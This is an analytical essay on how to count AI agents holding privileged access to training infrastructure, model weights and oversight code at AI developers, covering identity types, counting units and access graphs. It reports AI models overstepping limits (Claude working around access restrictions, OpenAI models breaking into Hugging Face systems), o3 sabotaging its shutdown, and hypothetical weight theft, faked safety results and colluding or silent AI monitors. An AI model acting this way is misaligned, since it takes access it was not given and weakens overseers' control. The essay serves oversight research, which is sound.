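# Counting AI agents that hold privileged access inside AI developers

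## Why count AI agents with privileged access, and what the count rests on

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. AI developers, the companies that train frontier models and use them in their own work, now run large numbers of agents to write code, start experiments and look after internal systems. Some of these agents hold privileged access, meaning permission to change or copy a developer's most important assets: its training infrastructure, its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and its oversight code (the software that monitors, tests, logs or restricts its AI systems). The number of agents with this access is relevant to whether people are keeping control of AI development, but it depends heavily on how the agents are counted.

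### What agents do inside AI developers

In September 2026 two developers published figures on their own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who work with coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and give them increasingly complex tasks. The company says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents' total was below the humans'. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at a time, and agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do.

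Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measurements: how much of the research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and where the computing power goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month. If the agent and decision counts cover the same agents, each averaged about 45 decisions an hour, day and night. A second system reviews the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people.

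Fifty transcripts a week is very little human attention for 30,000 agents, so control has to rest largely on what people decide beforehand about which systems an agent can reach and which of its actions need someone's approval. Mint's account gives no breakdown of the 30,000 by access. Some may only summarise experiment logs, while others may be able to change the monitor.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants affirmed in discussion that human oversight would probably decline as AI took on more of the research, because people would have less time to review work that was harder to read. This could happen even if the AI systems had no unwanted goals. Several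 participants also raised the more speculative possibility that AI systems with such goals could turn an automated research process to their own ends. In either case, the damage would depend on what the agents can change.

There is some evidence that agents do not always stay within the limits people set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the cases are not evidence that agents have tampered with training systems. But they are a reason to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it is able to do.

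### How one request gets through

A researcher might ask an AI agent to repair a fault in the program that starts training jobs. The agent reads the code, edits a copy, runs the tests and then pushes the change, or sends it to the repository, the shared store where the developer keeps its code. The server that runs the repository accepts or refuses requests by rule, so the quality of the agent's reasoning hardly matters after the push.

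The request carries an *identity*, the name by which a computer system recognises whoever or whatever is asking for access. It could be the researcher's own user name, a name that belongs to this agent alone, or one that twenty programs share. The server has no way to check who or what is using that name. An identity that belongs to software rather than a person is a *non-human identity*.

Anybody can type a name, so the request also needs proof. A *credential* is the secret or certificate that proves an identity, such as a password or a key, and checking it is called authentication. The check shows only that the sender had the secret. If the researcher has left a personal key on the machine where the agent runs, and the agent uses it, the check succeeds as it would for the researcher.

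Because sending a long-lived secret with every request is risky, many systems have the agent's software present the secret once to an issuing service. The service returns a *token*, a credential that carries stated permissions and usually expires, often within minutes or hours. Here the token might permit reading and writing in one repository for an hour. If the repair takes all afternoon, the agent will use several tokens for the same work.

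Once the server has accepted the agent's name, it checks what that name is allowed to do, a step called authorisation. Most organisations define *roles*, which are labelled bundles of permissions, and assign identities to them instead of setting permissions for each identity separately. A "contributor" might be able to propose changes, and a "maintainer" to merge them into the main version that everybody runs. If the agent is a contributor, the server holds its change until a maintainer approves it, whereas an agent that is itself a maintainer can merge the change directly unless another rule requires a second reader.

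After the merge, a different program builds the new version and installs it on the training cluster. That program works under a *service account*, a long-lived account made for programs, which several programs or agents may share. The agent never held the credential for that account, but its code runs on the cluster with some or all of the account's permissions there. The agent's role covered a repository, but its *effective access* (everything an identity can bring about, including through other systems it can change) extended to the machines that train models.

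Every system along the way writes *log entries*. An entry typically records the time, the identity, the action, the thing acted on and the outcome. The repository's log would list the push under whatever name the agent used, and the cluster's log would list the installation under the service account. Neither entry necessarily shows that an AI agent wrote the change, which running copy of the agent wrote it, or who asked for it.

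Anyone counting agents with privileged access has to work mostly from lists of identities, role assignments, issued tokens and logs. These are records of names and secrets, so the number of agents has to be inferred from them. The resulting count can be too low if several agents share a name, or too high if one agent uses several names.

### Four types of non-human identity

Even a perfect record would not settle which kind of identity to count. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides non-human identities into four types, based on a survey of about 80 sources. The paper is about businesses in general, not AI developers, and its four types are a proposal, not a standard. The division is useful here because each type gives a different count for the same situation. Suppose 200 researchers each run three copies of the same coding agent, with the same set-up and model.

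| Type | What it identifies | Typical record | How long it lasts | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model: its weights, design and origin | Model card, or a digital fingerprint of the weights | Until the developer retrains it | 1 |
| Agent | A set-up: instructions, persona, tools | Agent card, or a fingerprint of the instructions | One session or task | 1 |
| Workload | One running process on one machine | Short-lived certificate | As long as the process runs | 600 |
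| Delegated | Authority that a person or organisation has passed on | Token that can name both parties | As long as the grant allows | 200 if each researcher's copies share a grant, 600 if each copy has its own |

None of these numbers is wrong, but the workload figure comes closest to what most people would picture as "agents", though one agent needs a more careful definition than a table row can give. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a single set-up may run as thousands of workloads at once, and that a workload certificate proves only that a trusted process is running, not what it will do next. The agent type has a different weakness when counts are compared over time. The instructions, tools and credentials behind it can all change, so an agent type listed under the same name in January and June may have very different powers in each count.

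The delegated type overlaps with the other three, because a model, an agent or a workload can each hold a delegated grant. Such a grant traces back to a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. The permissions should narrow each time the holder passes authority on, so that an agent started by another agent cannot do more than the human at the start of the chain allowed. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth 2.0, a protocol that many websites and companies use for such grants, handles one handover well but cannot chain several. They found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. When the agent in the running case starts a helper, and the helper pushes the change, the link to the researcher may be missing from the record.

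### Metric #14: a list of permissions

The closest existing proposal to a count comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, put forward fourteen metrics for following how far AI takes over AI research and what that does to human oversight. By oversight they mean two things together: understanding the research process, and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. What they want to track in the end is a difference:

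oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Demand is how much oversight the process needs. It rises if agents make more errors than people, produce more work per day that needs review, or make individual decisions with higher stakes. Oversight achieved is the oversight that people and their tools actually carry out. Chan and colleagues distinguish this from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and monitoring tools a company could use. They separate the two because a company may have the capacity but not use it, because of cost or negligence.

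Metric #14, "AI permission lists", is on the demand side. A company would list the actions its AI systems may take and the level of human review or approval, if any, that each requires. The metric's examples are modifying production code, initiating training runs, deploying models, and accessing sensitive systems or data. The company would report the default for each action and note significant departures from it. In the running case, the list might allow an AI to "propose a change to training code" with no review and "merge a change to training code" with one person's approval. If merging later moved to "no review", that would suggest that demand for oversight had risen and that more of the research now ran on its own. The list covers policy, while Metric #7 is a survey of staff about the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions in practice.

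Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. A company that deploys agents already has to decide their permissions, and the metric requires recording those decisions in one place. They name it among the three most feasible starting points for companies that want to track how automation affects oversight. The company would still have to define the actions, collect the permissions from every team and keep the list current, which in a large company is probably more work than it sounds. They also rate the metric's sensitivity as moderate to high, depending on detail, because a full list could expose internal security practices and potential weak points. A summary such as "AI systems cannot autonomously modify production code" would reveal much less.

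They name three limitations. First, written permissions may differ from practice, because staff grant exceptions easily or approve changes without looking. A maintainer who approves an agent's fortieth change of the day without reading it still satisfies the entry "human approval". Second, it is unclear how finely to divide the actions. "Modify production code" covers both a spelling correction on a help page and a rewrite of the monitor, but a list detailed enough to separate them may fit only one company's systems, which would prevent comparison between companies. Third, the list doesn't account for reliability. If agents became much more reliable than people, a company could let them do more even as the need for oversight fell.

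The list also shows which actions are permitted but not how many agents can take them. Two developers could publish identical lists, one with fifty agents behind the entry "merge without review" and the other with five thousand. By Chan and colleagues' reasoning, the second has the greater demand for oversight, because the volume of work that needs review partly drives that demand. The main reason for a count is to supply this missing number. A count could also help a little with the first limitation. If staff base it on the credentials and roles that exist, rather than on the policy, it will include exceptions even if nobody thought them worth noting.

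The number of copies seems to matter more for everyday oversight than for the worst single event. Each extra copy produces changes that a person or a monitor has to check. But a count is a poor measure of the worst event, because copies of one model tend to share its faults and a single agent with permission to copy the weights could be enough for a disaster.

Toner and colleagues propose no comparable indicator. Their summary lists seven signs of automation inside AI companies, including the distribution of research spending, employment patterns, the gap between internal and public models, and researchers' impressions, but none concerns permissions or access. The closest is the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring this roughly by how often humans review or intervene, and by the share of improvements for which AI would deserve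 first authorship. They mark this indicator as especially valuable but not as especially easy to collect. The omission of access should not be given much weight, because they call the list incomplete and drew it from a longer set of candidates, and the workshop took place more than a year before Anthropic had 30,000 agents working on one platform.

### More power or different bookkeeping

After agents began writing code at Anthropic, a line of code no longer represented the same amount of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the company's internal records to show how much AI contributes to its engineering and research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code entering the production codebase, and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.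 Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the boost from one recent model was fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

A count of privileged agents can mislead because an administrator can change it without any agent doing anything. If 400 agents push code under one shared service account and the security team sensibly gives each its own identity, the number of non-human identities with write access goes from 1 to 400 in an afternoon, though no agent can do anything new. If somebody then adds the right to merge without review to the role that all 400 hold, each agent can change the main version of the training code with no human involved, but the number of identities with write access is still 400.

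In the first case the number rises while the agents' power stays the same, and in the second their power rises while the number stays the same. Which of these changes would show up in a published figure depends on its counting convention, meaning the stated rules for unit, scope, time and duplicates. The question is when a rise in the number means that agents hold more power, and when it means only that the way of counting changed.

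## What counts as one agent

A counting convention has to specify what counts as one. In a count of employees, the unit is a person, which needs no definition. An AI agent is harder to define because software can copy it, split it or merge it with another agent while it works.

### From models to swarms

The broadest definition counts each model as one agent. At this level, two products built on the same weights have the same identity even if they behave differently, as Otsuka and colleagues note. A narrower definition counts each configured agent, which is a model with particular instructions and tools. If a developer sets up one model as both a code reviewer that can only read the repository and a release assistant that can merge changes, the developer has one model and two configured agents.

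An agent instance is one running copy of a configured agent, with its own history, tools and memory. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare IDs for agent instances to the process IDs of an operating system. When someone opens the same text editor three times, there is one program on the disk and three processes in memory. The operating system gives each process a number so that it can watch one, limit its resources or stop it without affecting the others. An ID for each agent instance would allow the same with a misbehaving agent. An instance is distinct from the hardware it runs on, since one chip may compute answers for many instances in a single batch.

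An operating system can list every process on its machine because it started them all. But a developer's agent platform can do this only for the agents it starts itself, so its count can miss an agent that a researcher runs from a laptop.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, ties an instance to a user and a context window, which is the text the model is working from. It separates instances by causal independence, meaning that what happens in one has no effect on another unless the two interact or change something they share. If a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer and continues from both versions, there are two instances, because neither branch affects the other. If software merges two users' instances into one that can draw on both histories, there are three, because the original two can keep running.

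The exception for shared things is broad inside an AI developer. The 2024 paper's example is a bank account, but a developer's agents share repositories, job queues and notes. Forty instances that edit the same training code have separate histories but little other independence.

A copy is a new instance made from an existing one. It may start with only the original's weights, with the weights and instructions, or with the whole conversation so far. A copy that starts with the conversation and then continues separately is called a fork, or branch. A swarm is a group of instances working on one task at the same time, whether or not they are copies of each other.

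A sub-agent is an instance that another agent started to do part of its task. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, each subagent has its own context window, instructions, tool access and permissions, and returns only a summary to the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A sub-agent therefore need not be a copy of its parent. The term describes who started an instance rather than what it was made from, so an instance can be both a sub-agent and a copy, and many are. Because every sub-agent is already an instance, adding sub-agents to a total of instances counts them twice.

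Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, turn distinctions like these into rules for issuing identities. (Zero trust means checking every request, wherever it comes from.) A long-lived agent keeps one ID through restarts, as long as its core attributes and memory persist. Each run of a short-lived agent is a new instance with a new ID, even if it lasts only seconds. A copy or fork gets its own ID and a record of its parent, so an agent and its seventeen copies have eighteen IDs. A sub-agent also gets its own ID and a record of its parent, and others must be able to verify that link.

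Microsoft recommends nearly the opposite for copies. Its planning guide for Entra Agent ID, a service that gives agents identities in a company's directory, advises one identity per "logical agent" and says that extra replicas do not justify more. In one example, a retailer has three agents, for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory, each with its own identity. If the retailer ran fifty replicas of each, it would have 150 instances but still three identities. The companion guide to design patterns adds that giving every replica an identity would add overhead without improving audit, access control or accountability. For large numbers of short-lived agents, Microsoft suggests shared identities, with session identifiers in the application to distinguish interactions.

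In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in where they record instances. Microsoft would keep them in the application's session records, while Huang and colleagues would give each one its own identity. A count of identities in the directory would therefore be 1 under Microsoft's rule and 18 under the other. Microsoft's claim that separate identities bring no audit benefit seems too strong for AI agents. Replicas of an ordinary web server are interchangeable, but two instances of one agent have usually read different things. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document that only one instance opened, an investigator will want to know which one.

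### Seventeen copies and a home network

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story that includes all of these units. Arbel and Salib are law professors and Goldstein is a philosopher, and they are interested in who should answer for harm that AI agents cause.

In the story, set in 2030, a user lets an agent called Claude 6.1-Agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of small agents built on Qwen, an open-source model, probes the router and looks for access points nearby. The household's Alexa coordinates with the swarm, and after twenty minutes it reports that the connection could be 60% better.

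Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. The user asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with AIs of its own, and that something calling itself Claude 6.1-Agent, build 3847.20b, had approved one of the routes. Nobody claims that build, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues then ask how many AI actors the story contains, and the answer depends on which unit is counted.

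| Unit | Count in the story | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | At least 3 | Which models Alexa and MeshBoost run on |
| Configured agent | At least 5 | Whether the unclaimed build is a sixth, and whether the copies had different instructions |
| Running instance | 18 Claudes, plus the others | How many Qwen, GPT-7 and MeshBoost instances ran, and whether the unclaimed Claude is a nineteenth |
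| Sub-agent | At least 17 | Who started the Qwen agents |
| Group working on one task | 1 or 2 | Whether MeshBoost belonged to the effort or only answered questions |

A good record would remove most of the uncertainty in the right-hand column, but the original Claude and its copies would still be one model, one configured agent (if they all had the same instructions) and eighteen instances.

### Thin and thick identity

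Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes an answer might serve. *Thin identity* ties each action of an AI to a human principal. They compare it to the rules that require banks to establish who their customers are. In their example, one person tricked a GPT-7 instance out of its safeguards and told it to take over home networks by offering to "optimise" them. The instance started fifteen Qwen agents to help, and an innocent Claude fell for the offer. Thin identity here means finding that person. The number of agents hardly matters, because the person is as responsible for sixteen as for one. The records only have to distinguish agents well enough that nobody is held responsible for someone else's.

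*Thick identity* means sorting AIs into separate, lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need this, because the people who use agents often cannot foresee or watch what the agents do. In those cases, they want the law to act on the AI itself, for instance by taking away resources it needs for its goals. A sanction works only if it reaches the right target. As they put it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, punishing Claude will not deter Qwen. They say this does not require AIs to be conscious, only to behave as if they pursue goals and respond to incentives.

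Their argument that the units must follow goals uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did and take the punishment while Betty carries on. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both. The right number of agents for deterrence therefore depends on the twins' goals, even though there are two bodies in both cases.

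By the same reasoning, the version of the story with the trickster might contain two thick agents: the GPT-7 instance with its fifteen Qwen helpers, and the eighteen Claudes. This grouping differs from grouping by model or by instance. It is also a guess, because nobody in the story knows what goals any of the agents had.

Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to doing better than guessing at what counts as one agent. In a swarm, it is hard to find where one bundle of beliefs and desires stops and the next begins. Agents built on different companies' models can work together so smoothly that dividing them by model makes little sense. An agent's weights, instructions and conversation may all be replaced in turn, like the planks of the ship of Theseus, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Some instances exist for one small job and others for years, which makes it difficult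 to set general rules. When an agent is copied, it is unclear which copy is the original and how much a copy has to inherit to count as the same agent. Finally, researchers cannot read goals off a model's weights and have to infer them from behaviour, but two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

A developer could get around most of these difficulties by consistently applying a rule, such as treating new weights as a new agent, but no rule would make agents' goals visible. Arbel and colleagues would have the law create a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, rather than try to identify the thick units by inspection. The managing AIs would risk the company's money whenever they shared control with AIs that had different goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this pressure to produce groups with common goals. Whatever its merits for the wider economy, the proposal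 gives a developer no way to sort the tens of thousands of agents it already runs.

### Why the purpose has to choose the unit

Some plants are similarly hard to count. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI systems, begins with a grove in Utah where about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees grow from one root system. They could be counted as 47,000 individuals, because cutting one down leaves the others standing, or as one, because they share roots and genes. The essay suggests that an individual AI could be a single conversation, a model, a family of successive models, a character that could move from one model to another, or a loose collective of similar systems. The right count depends on its purpose. In the grove, somebody estimating timber would count trunks, while somebody estimating genetic diversity would count one plant.

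Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows.

1. A count needs a rule for when two things are the same thing. Without a rule there is no number.
2. For people the obvious rules agree. One body normally goes with one memory, one set of intentions and one legal name, so it makes no difference which of these a census counts.
3. For AI agents the rules come apart, as they do in the story of the home network.
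4. A unit suits a purpose if the total rises and falls with the quantity that the purpose is about.
5. Different purposes are about quantities that can change separately. Seventeen new copies add to the work that people or monitors must review, but they add no new model whose faults somebody has to find. A new model brings new faults even if the number of instances stays the same.
6. So no one unit suits every purpose, and anyone who counts agents has to say what the count is for before choosing the unit.

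Many readers will want to resist the third step, since perhaps one of these things really is the agent and the other units are only ways of talking. Philosophers disagree about this. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that people talk to virtual entities bound to a thread of conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On a hardware view, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, several individuals would take turns in one conversation, because many machines may serve it. The *virtual instance* view avoids this by identifying the individual with the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. If a system passes a conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model partway through, there are two individuals on the virtual instance view but only one on Chalmers's thread view, because the later model takes over the earlier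 one's context. *Where is the Mind?* favors counting two.

Settling the debate over how to count minds would not tell a security team how many running agents could merge code that afternoon. An agent that switches models in the middle of a repair normally keeps the same task, tools and credentials. For an access count, it makes sense to record it as one instance and note the change of model, even if two minds turn out to be involved. The premise that the counting rules differ requires only that they give different totals, which they plainly do.

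The choice of definition matters less if each instance is linked to its ancestors. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues point out that such links make rival definitions of an instance equivalent for the functions of an ID. If a fork's record leads back to the agent it came from, an investigator can find their shared history whether or not the fork counts as a new instance. But the definition still matters for counting. Anyone can work out the number of configured agents or swarms from a list of instances with their parents, tasks and set-ups, but a list of configured agents is not enough to work out how many instances ran. The links are also easy to lose. The same paper notes that a user can copy the text of one instance into a new one by hand, and the platform will record no connection.

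### When copies act as one

So far, this section has treated the instance as a fairly safe unit for measuring workload or exposure. A critic could reply that eighteen copies with the same goals are not eighteen separate actors for purposes of control, so counting instances would overstate the number of independent actors. Counting accounts would be no better, because it would hide that agents under different names were working together.

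*The Pando Problem* lends this reply some support. Many safety schemes set one AI to check another, and the essay points out that the game theory behind them depends on who the players are. It suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hardly possible, because you know too much about what each hand will do. AIs with similar training might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each predicts that systems like itself will act in a certain way and takes that prediction as a reason to do the same. The essay offers this as a way of thinking and reports no experiment that shows it.

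Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, of whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among models that already resisted, resistance increased when the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. One added sentence in a prompt is weak evidence for this, because it also makes the shutdown sound more final. A model that has picked up from fiction how a threatened machine behaves might react the same way without any concern for copies.

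The reply holds even if the agents share only faults and not loyalty. Suppose a developer requires two AI reviewers to approve each change to its training code, and each reviewer misses one dangerous change in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred, but if they are copies that fail on exactly the same changes, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed and the rate stays at one in ten.

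Statisticians have a standard way to express the cases in between. If the errors of *n* reviewers all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the average of their judgements is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With eighteen reviewers and no correlation, the effective number is 18. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 6.7, and 0.5 to about 1.9. So even moderate similarity would make the number of instances a very poor guide to the number of independent checks a developer has. The correlation would have to be measured by testing the agents concerned, and it would probably vary by task.

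There are also reasons not to count all copies as one agent. Copies receive different tasks and read different material, and an attacker may take over only one of them. An agent may also have what Arbel and colleagues, borrowing a term from philosophy, call an *indexical* goal, which is achieved only if that particular agent achieves it. For example, a climber who wants to reach a summit is not satisfied when a friend gets there. Copies with such goals could compete with each other.

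Counting accounts is less reliable than counting instances, and the total can be too low or too high. Eighteen copies under one account count as 1, whether they are carrying out a single plan or undoing each other's work. If the same copies are spread over eighteen researchers' accounts, they count as 18, and the total doesn't show that they belong to one swarm.

The critic is right that nobody should treat the number of instances as the number of independent actors. But groups of instances that share goals are not a better unit for an access count, because there is no reliable way to observe them. The work of oversight also grows with every copy, regardless of the copies' goals.

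### Units for an access count

An access count measures what agents can do to the systems that matter, and two of the units are enough for that. The configured agent is the natural unit for permissions, since a developer decides once what a set-up may do and the decision applies to every copy. Exposure is the number of separate lines of action that could use those permissions at a given moment, so its natural unit is the running instance. A developer can define both units without taking a view about selves, minds or goals, using things its own platform controls, namely which instructions and tools it loaded and which runs it started and has not yet stopped.

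The other candidates work better as entries in each instance's record than as totals. The record should include the instance's model, because copies of a model share its faults, as well as its parent, task and principal. A developer can then group instances into swarms when it investigates an incident, or by model when somebody finds a flaw in one. A count of swarms alone would be unreliable because it depends on where one task ends and the next begins, and two teams could easily disagree about that.

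Suppose each of the 600 copies in the earlier example of 200 researchers starts seventeen more with the same set-up, as in the story. The number of instances would rise to 10,800 within minutes, but the number of configured agents would stay at one. Neither total would change if the developer let that set-up merge code without review. For the count to reflect a new permission, the convention also has to specify which powers qualify an agent for inclusion.

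## What counts as privileged access

In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as one "authorized (and therefore, trusted) to perform security-relevant functions" that ordinary users may not perform. These functions include creating accounts, changing system settings, managing cryptographic keys and bypassing protections against malicious software, according to NIST guidance reproduced in CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Functions*.

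NIST's terms can be extended to AI agents fairly easily. NIST defines *least privilege* as the principle that users should have only the access their tasks require, and one version of the definition includes "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent fairly well.

The definition of a privileged user has two weaknesses as a counting rule. It compares a user with ordinary users, so if a developer lets every coding agent merge changes to the training code, merging no longer counts as privileged and the number of privileged agents falls as access spreads. It also depends on authorisation, so it misses an agent that isn't authorised to use the training cluster but whose code runs there anyway. A count needs a fixed list of privileged actions and a rule for indirect access to be comparable from year to year.

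### Training infrastructure, weights and oversight code

One way to draw up the list is to start from what could go wrong. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 experts discussed the risks of letting agents do most of a developer's research. The scenarios include unauthorised training runs, tampering with training data, faked safety results and theft of model weights. These are hypothetical, but each depends on particular actions.

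Privileged access to training infrastructure means being able to start, stop or change a training run, alter the code or data that goes into it, or change the settings of the machines. "Write access" is a poor label for these abilities. An agent may be able to launch a run from code it cannot edit, which uses the developer's computing power but isn't writing in the usual sense. The label would also cover an agent that can write to a scratch folder on the cluster that no training run reads.

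For model weights, an agent listed as "read-only" may have the most serious access of all, because copying a file requires only permission to read it. If an agent with write access overwrites the weights, the developer can restore them from a backup, but it cannot recall a copy that is already outside the company. Clymer and colleagues add that an AI system could keep improving after it leaked.

To take a copy of a model's weights, an agent must be able to both read them and send a large amount of data somewhere less well guarded, so that combination is the one to watch for. Common protections therefore include limiting outgoing data and requiring more than one person to approve access. Using a model is different, because an agent that sends prompts gets text back and never handles the weights, although the software that runs the model has to read them.

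Editing any oversight code counts as privileged access. So do some actions that change no code, such as dismissing an alert, raising an alert threshold or granting an exception. Read access can also count, because a hidden safety test loses much of its value once the system being tested has seen the questions.

Clymer and colleagues describe an AI overseer that fails to report harmful behaviour in another AI. Such an agent can do damage without write access, by staying silent. A count of agents with power over oversight should therefore include AI monitors, even if their permissions look harmless.

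### What agents can reach inside developers

No developer has published a full map of its agents' access, so outside analyses rely on partial disclosures. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a developer may let internal systems read proprietary code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and work with other internal AI systems, which it never lets customers' systems do. In some set-ups, one AI system decides which others to call on, so an agent without access to a computing cluster might be able to ask for help from one that has it.

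In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model a generic frontier developer and applied three hazard analysis methods from other safety-critical industries. In their model, agents can write to the codebase and infrastructure, and potentially to the pipelines that train and evaluate the agents themselves. As safeguards, people ordinarily review agents' code before it is added to the codebase, and they usually have to approve any command that isn't on an allowed list. At least some agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to other systems. Carlucci and colleagues warn that no particular company necessarily works this way.

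According to the analysis, public documents describe the access controls, the list of allowed commands and the sandboxes in some detail, but do not identify who writes the policy that these enforce. Somebody inside each company may well have that job. Without such a person, the main remaining check is code review, where reviewers look at changes one at a time and can miss how much access many small exceptions add up to. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, a summary of the analysis, lists the build-up of permission exceptions as one of several kinds of drift that each seem sensible when somebody approves them.

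An accurate list of permissions can also miss what agents are able to do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A list of those models' permissions would not have shown any access to Hugging Face.

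### Granted, effective, used and approval-free access

A statement such as "400 agents have access to the training cluster" could mean four different things.

*Granted access* is what the permission records allow. *Effective access* is what an agent can bring about by any route. *Used access* is what the logs show an agent did over some period. *Approval-free access* is the part of effective access that an agent can use without a person first approving the specific action.

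Granted access is usually part of effective access, but not always. For example, an agent's role may allow it to write to the cluster while its sandbox has no network connection to the cluster. The agent then can't use the permission unless somebody changes the sandbox.

Used access, which is recorded in logs, is a poor measure of exposure because an agent that has never read the weights may still be able to. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend that evaluations examine both what agents did and what unauthorised effects remain possible. Used access is more helpful for checking least privilege. If 300 agents can merge code and 40 have done so in the past three months, the other 260 may not need the permission, although some may need it for rare tasks such as undoing a bad release.

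Whether access is approval-free depends on what counts as approval. Zhou and Zhang define approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. Monitoring after the event does not meet that definition. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrived roughly half an hour later, and a risk score can arrive after a change has entered the codebase. An automated monitor that blocks actions before they run, like the one Anthropic described in September, is a stronger safeguard, but no person makes the decision. A developer could reasonably report agents under such a monitor on a separate line, but should not count them as needing human approval.

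The approval also has to cover the specific action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that systems should check authority each time an agent calls a tool, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. They hold that a valid credential doesn't establish that the right person authorised this action for this task. By that standard, a researcher who clicks "allow everything" at the start of the day has approved very little of what the agent does later.

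### Finding effective access with a graph

A developer can work out effective access by drawing a graph, which in mathematics means a set of points joined by lines or arrows. Here the points are identities, permissions and systems. An arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can use it to control the second. An agent's effective access is every point it can reach by following the arrows, however many steps that takes. If R(*a*) is the set of points that agent *a* can reach, then

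effective count = number of agents *a* for which R(*a*) includes a privileged action

Suppose a developer has three agents and, to keep things simple, a list with only one privileged action: writing to the training cluster.

| Agent | What its permissions allow | How it can reach the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster agent | Write to the training cluster | Directly |
| Merge agent | Merge changes to the training code | A pipeline installs the merged code on the cluster, using its own service account |
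| Permissions agent | Edit the file that sets permissions | It can give itself, or another agent, permission to write to the cluster |

Only the cluster agent has the permission, so the direct count is one. But all three agents can change what runs on the cluster, so the effective count is three. (On a full list of privileged actions, the permissions agent would count directly as well, because the rules that restrict agents are part of the oversight code.)

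Suppose that last month the cluster agent was idle, the merge agent merged forty changes that the pipeline then installed, and the permissions agent only updated access to the meeting-room calendar. Only the merge agent used privileged access, so the used count is one. The direct count is also one, but it refers to a different agent.

To get the approval-free count, the developer removes every arrow that requires a person's approval and searches the graph again. If a person must approve each edit to the permissions file, and the other two agents can act without approval, the count is two. That count is correct only if the permissions agent cannot change the approval rule. If the rule is in a second file that this agent can edit without approval, the count is three again.

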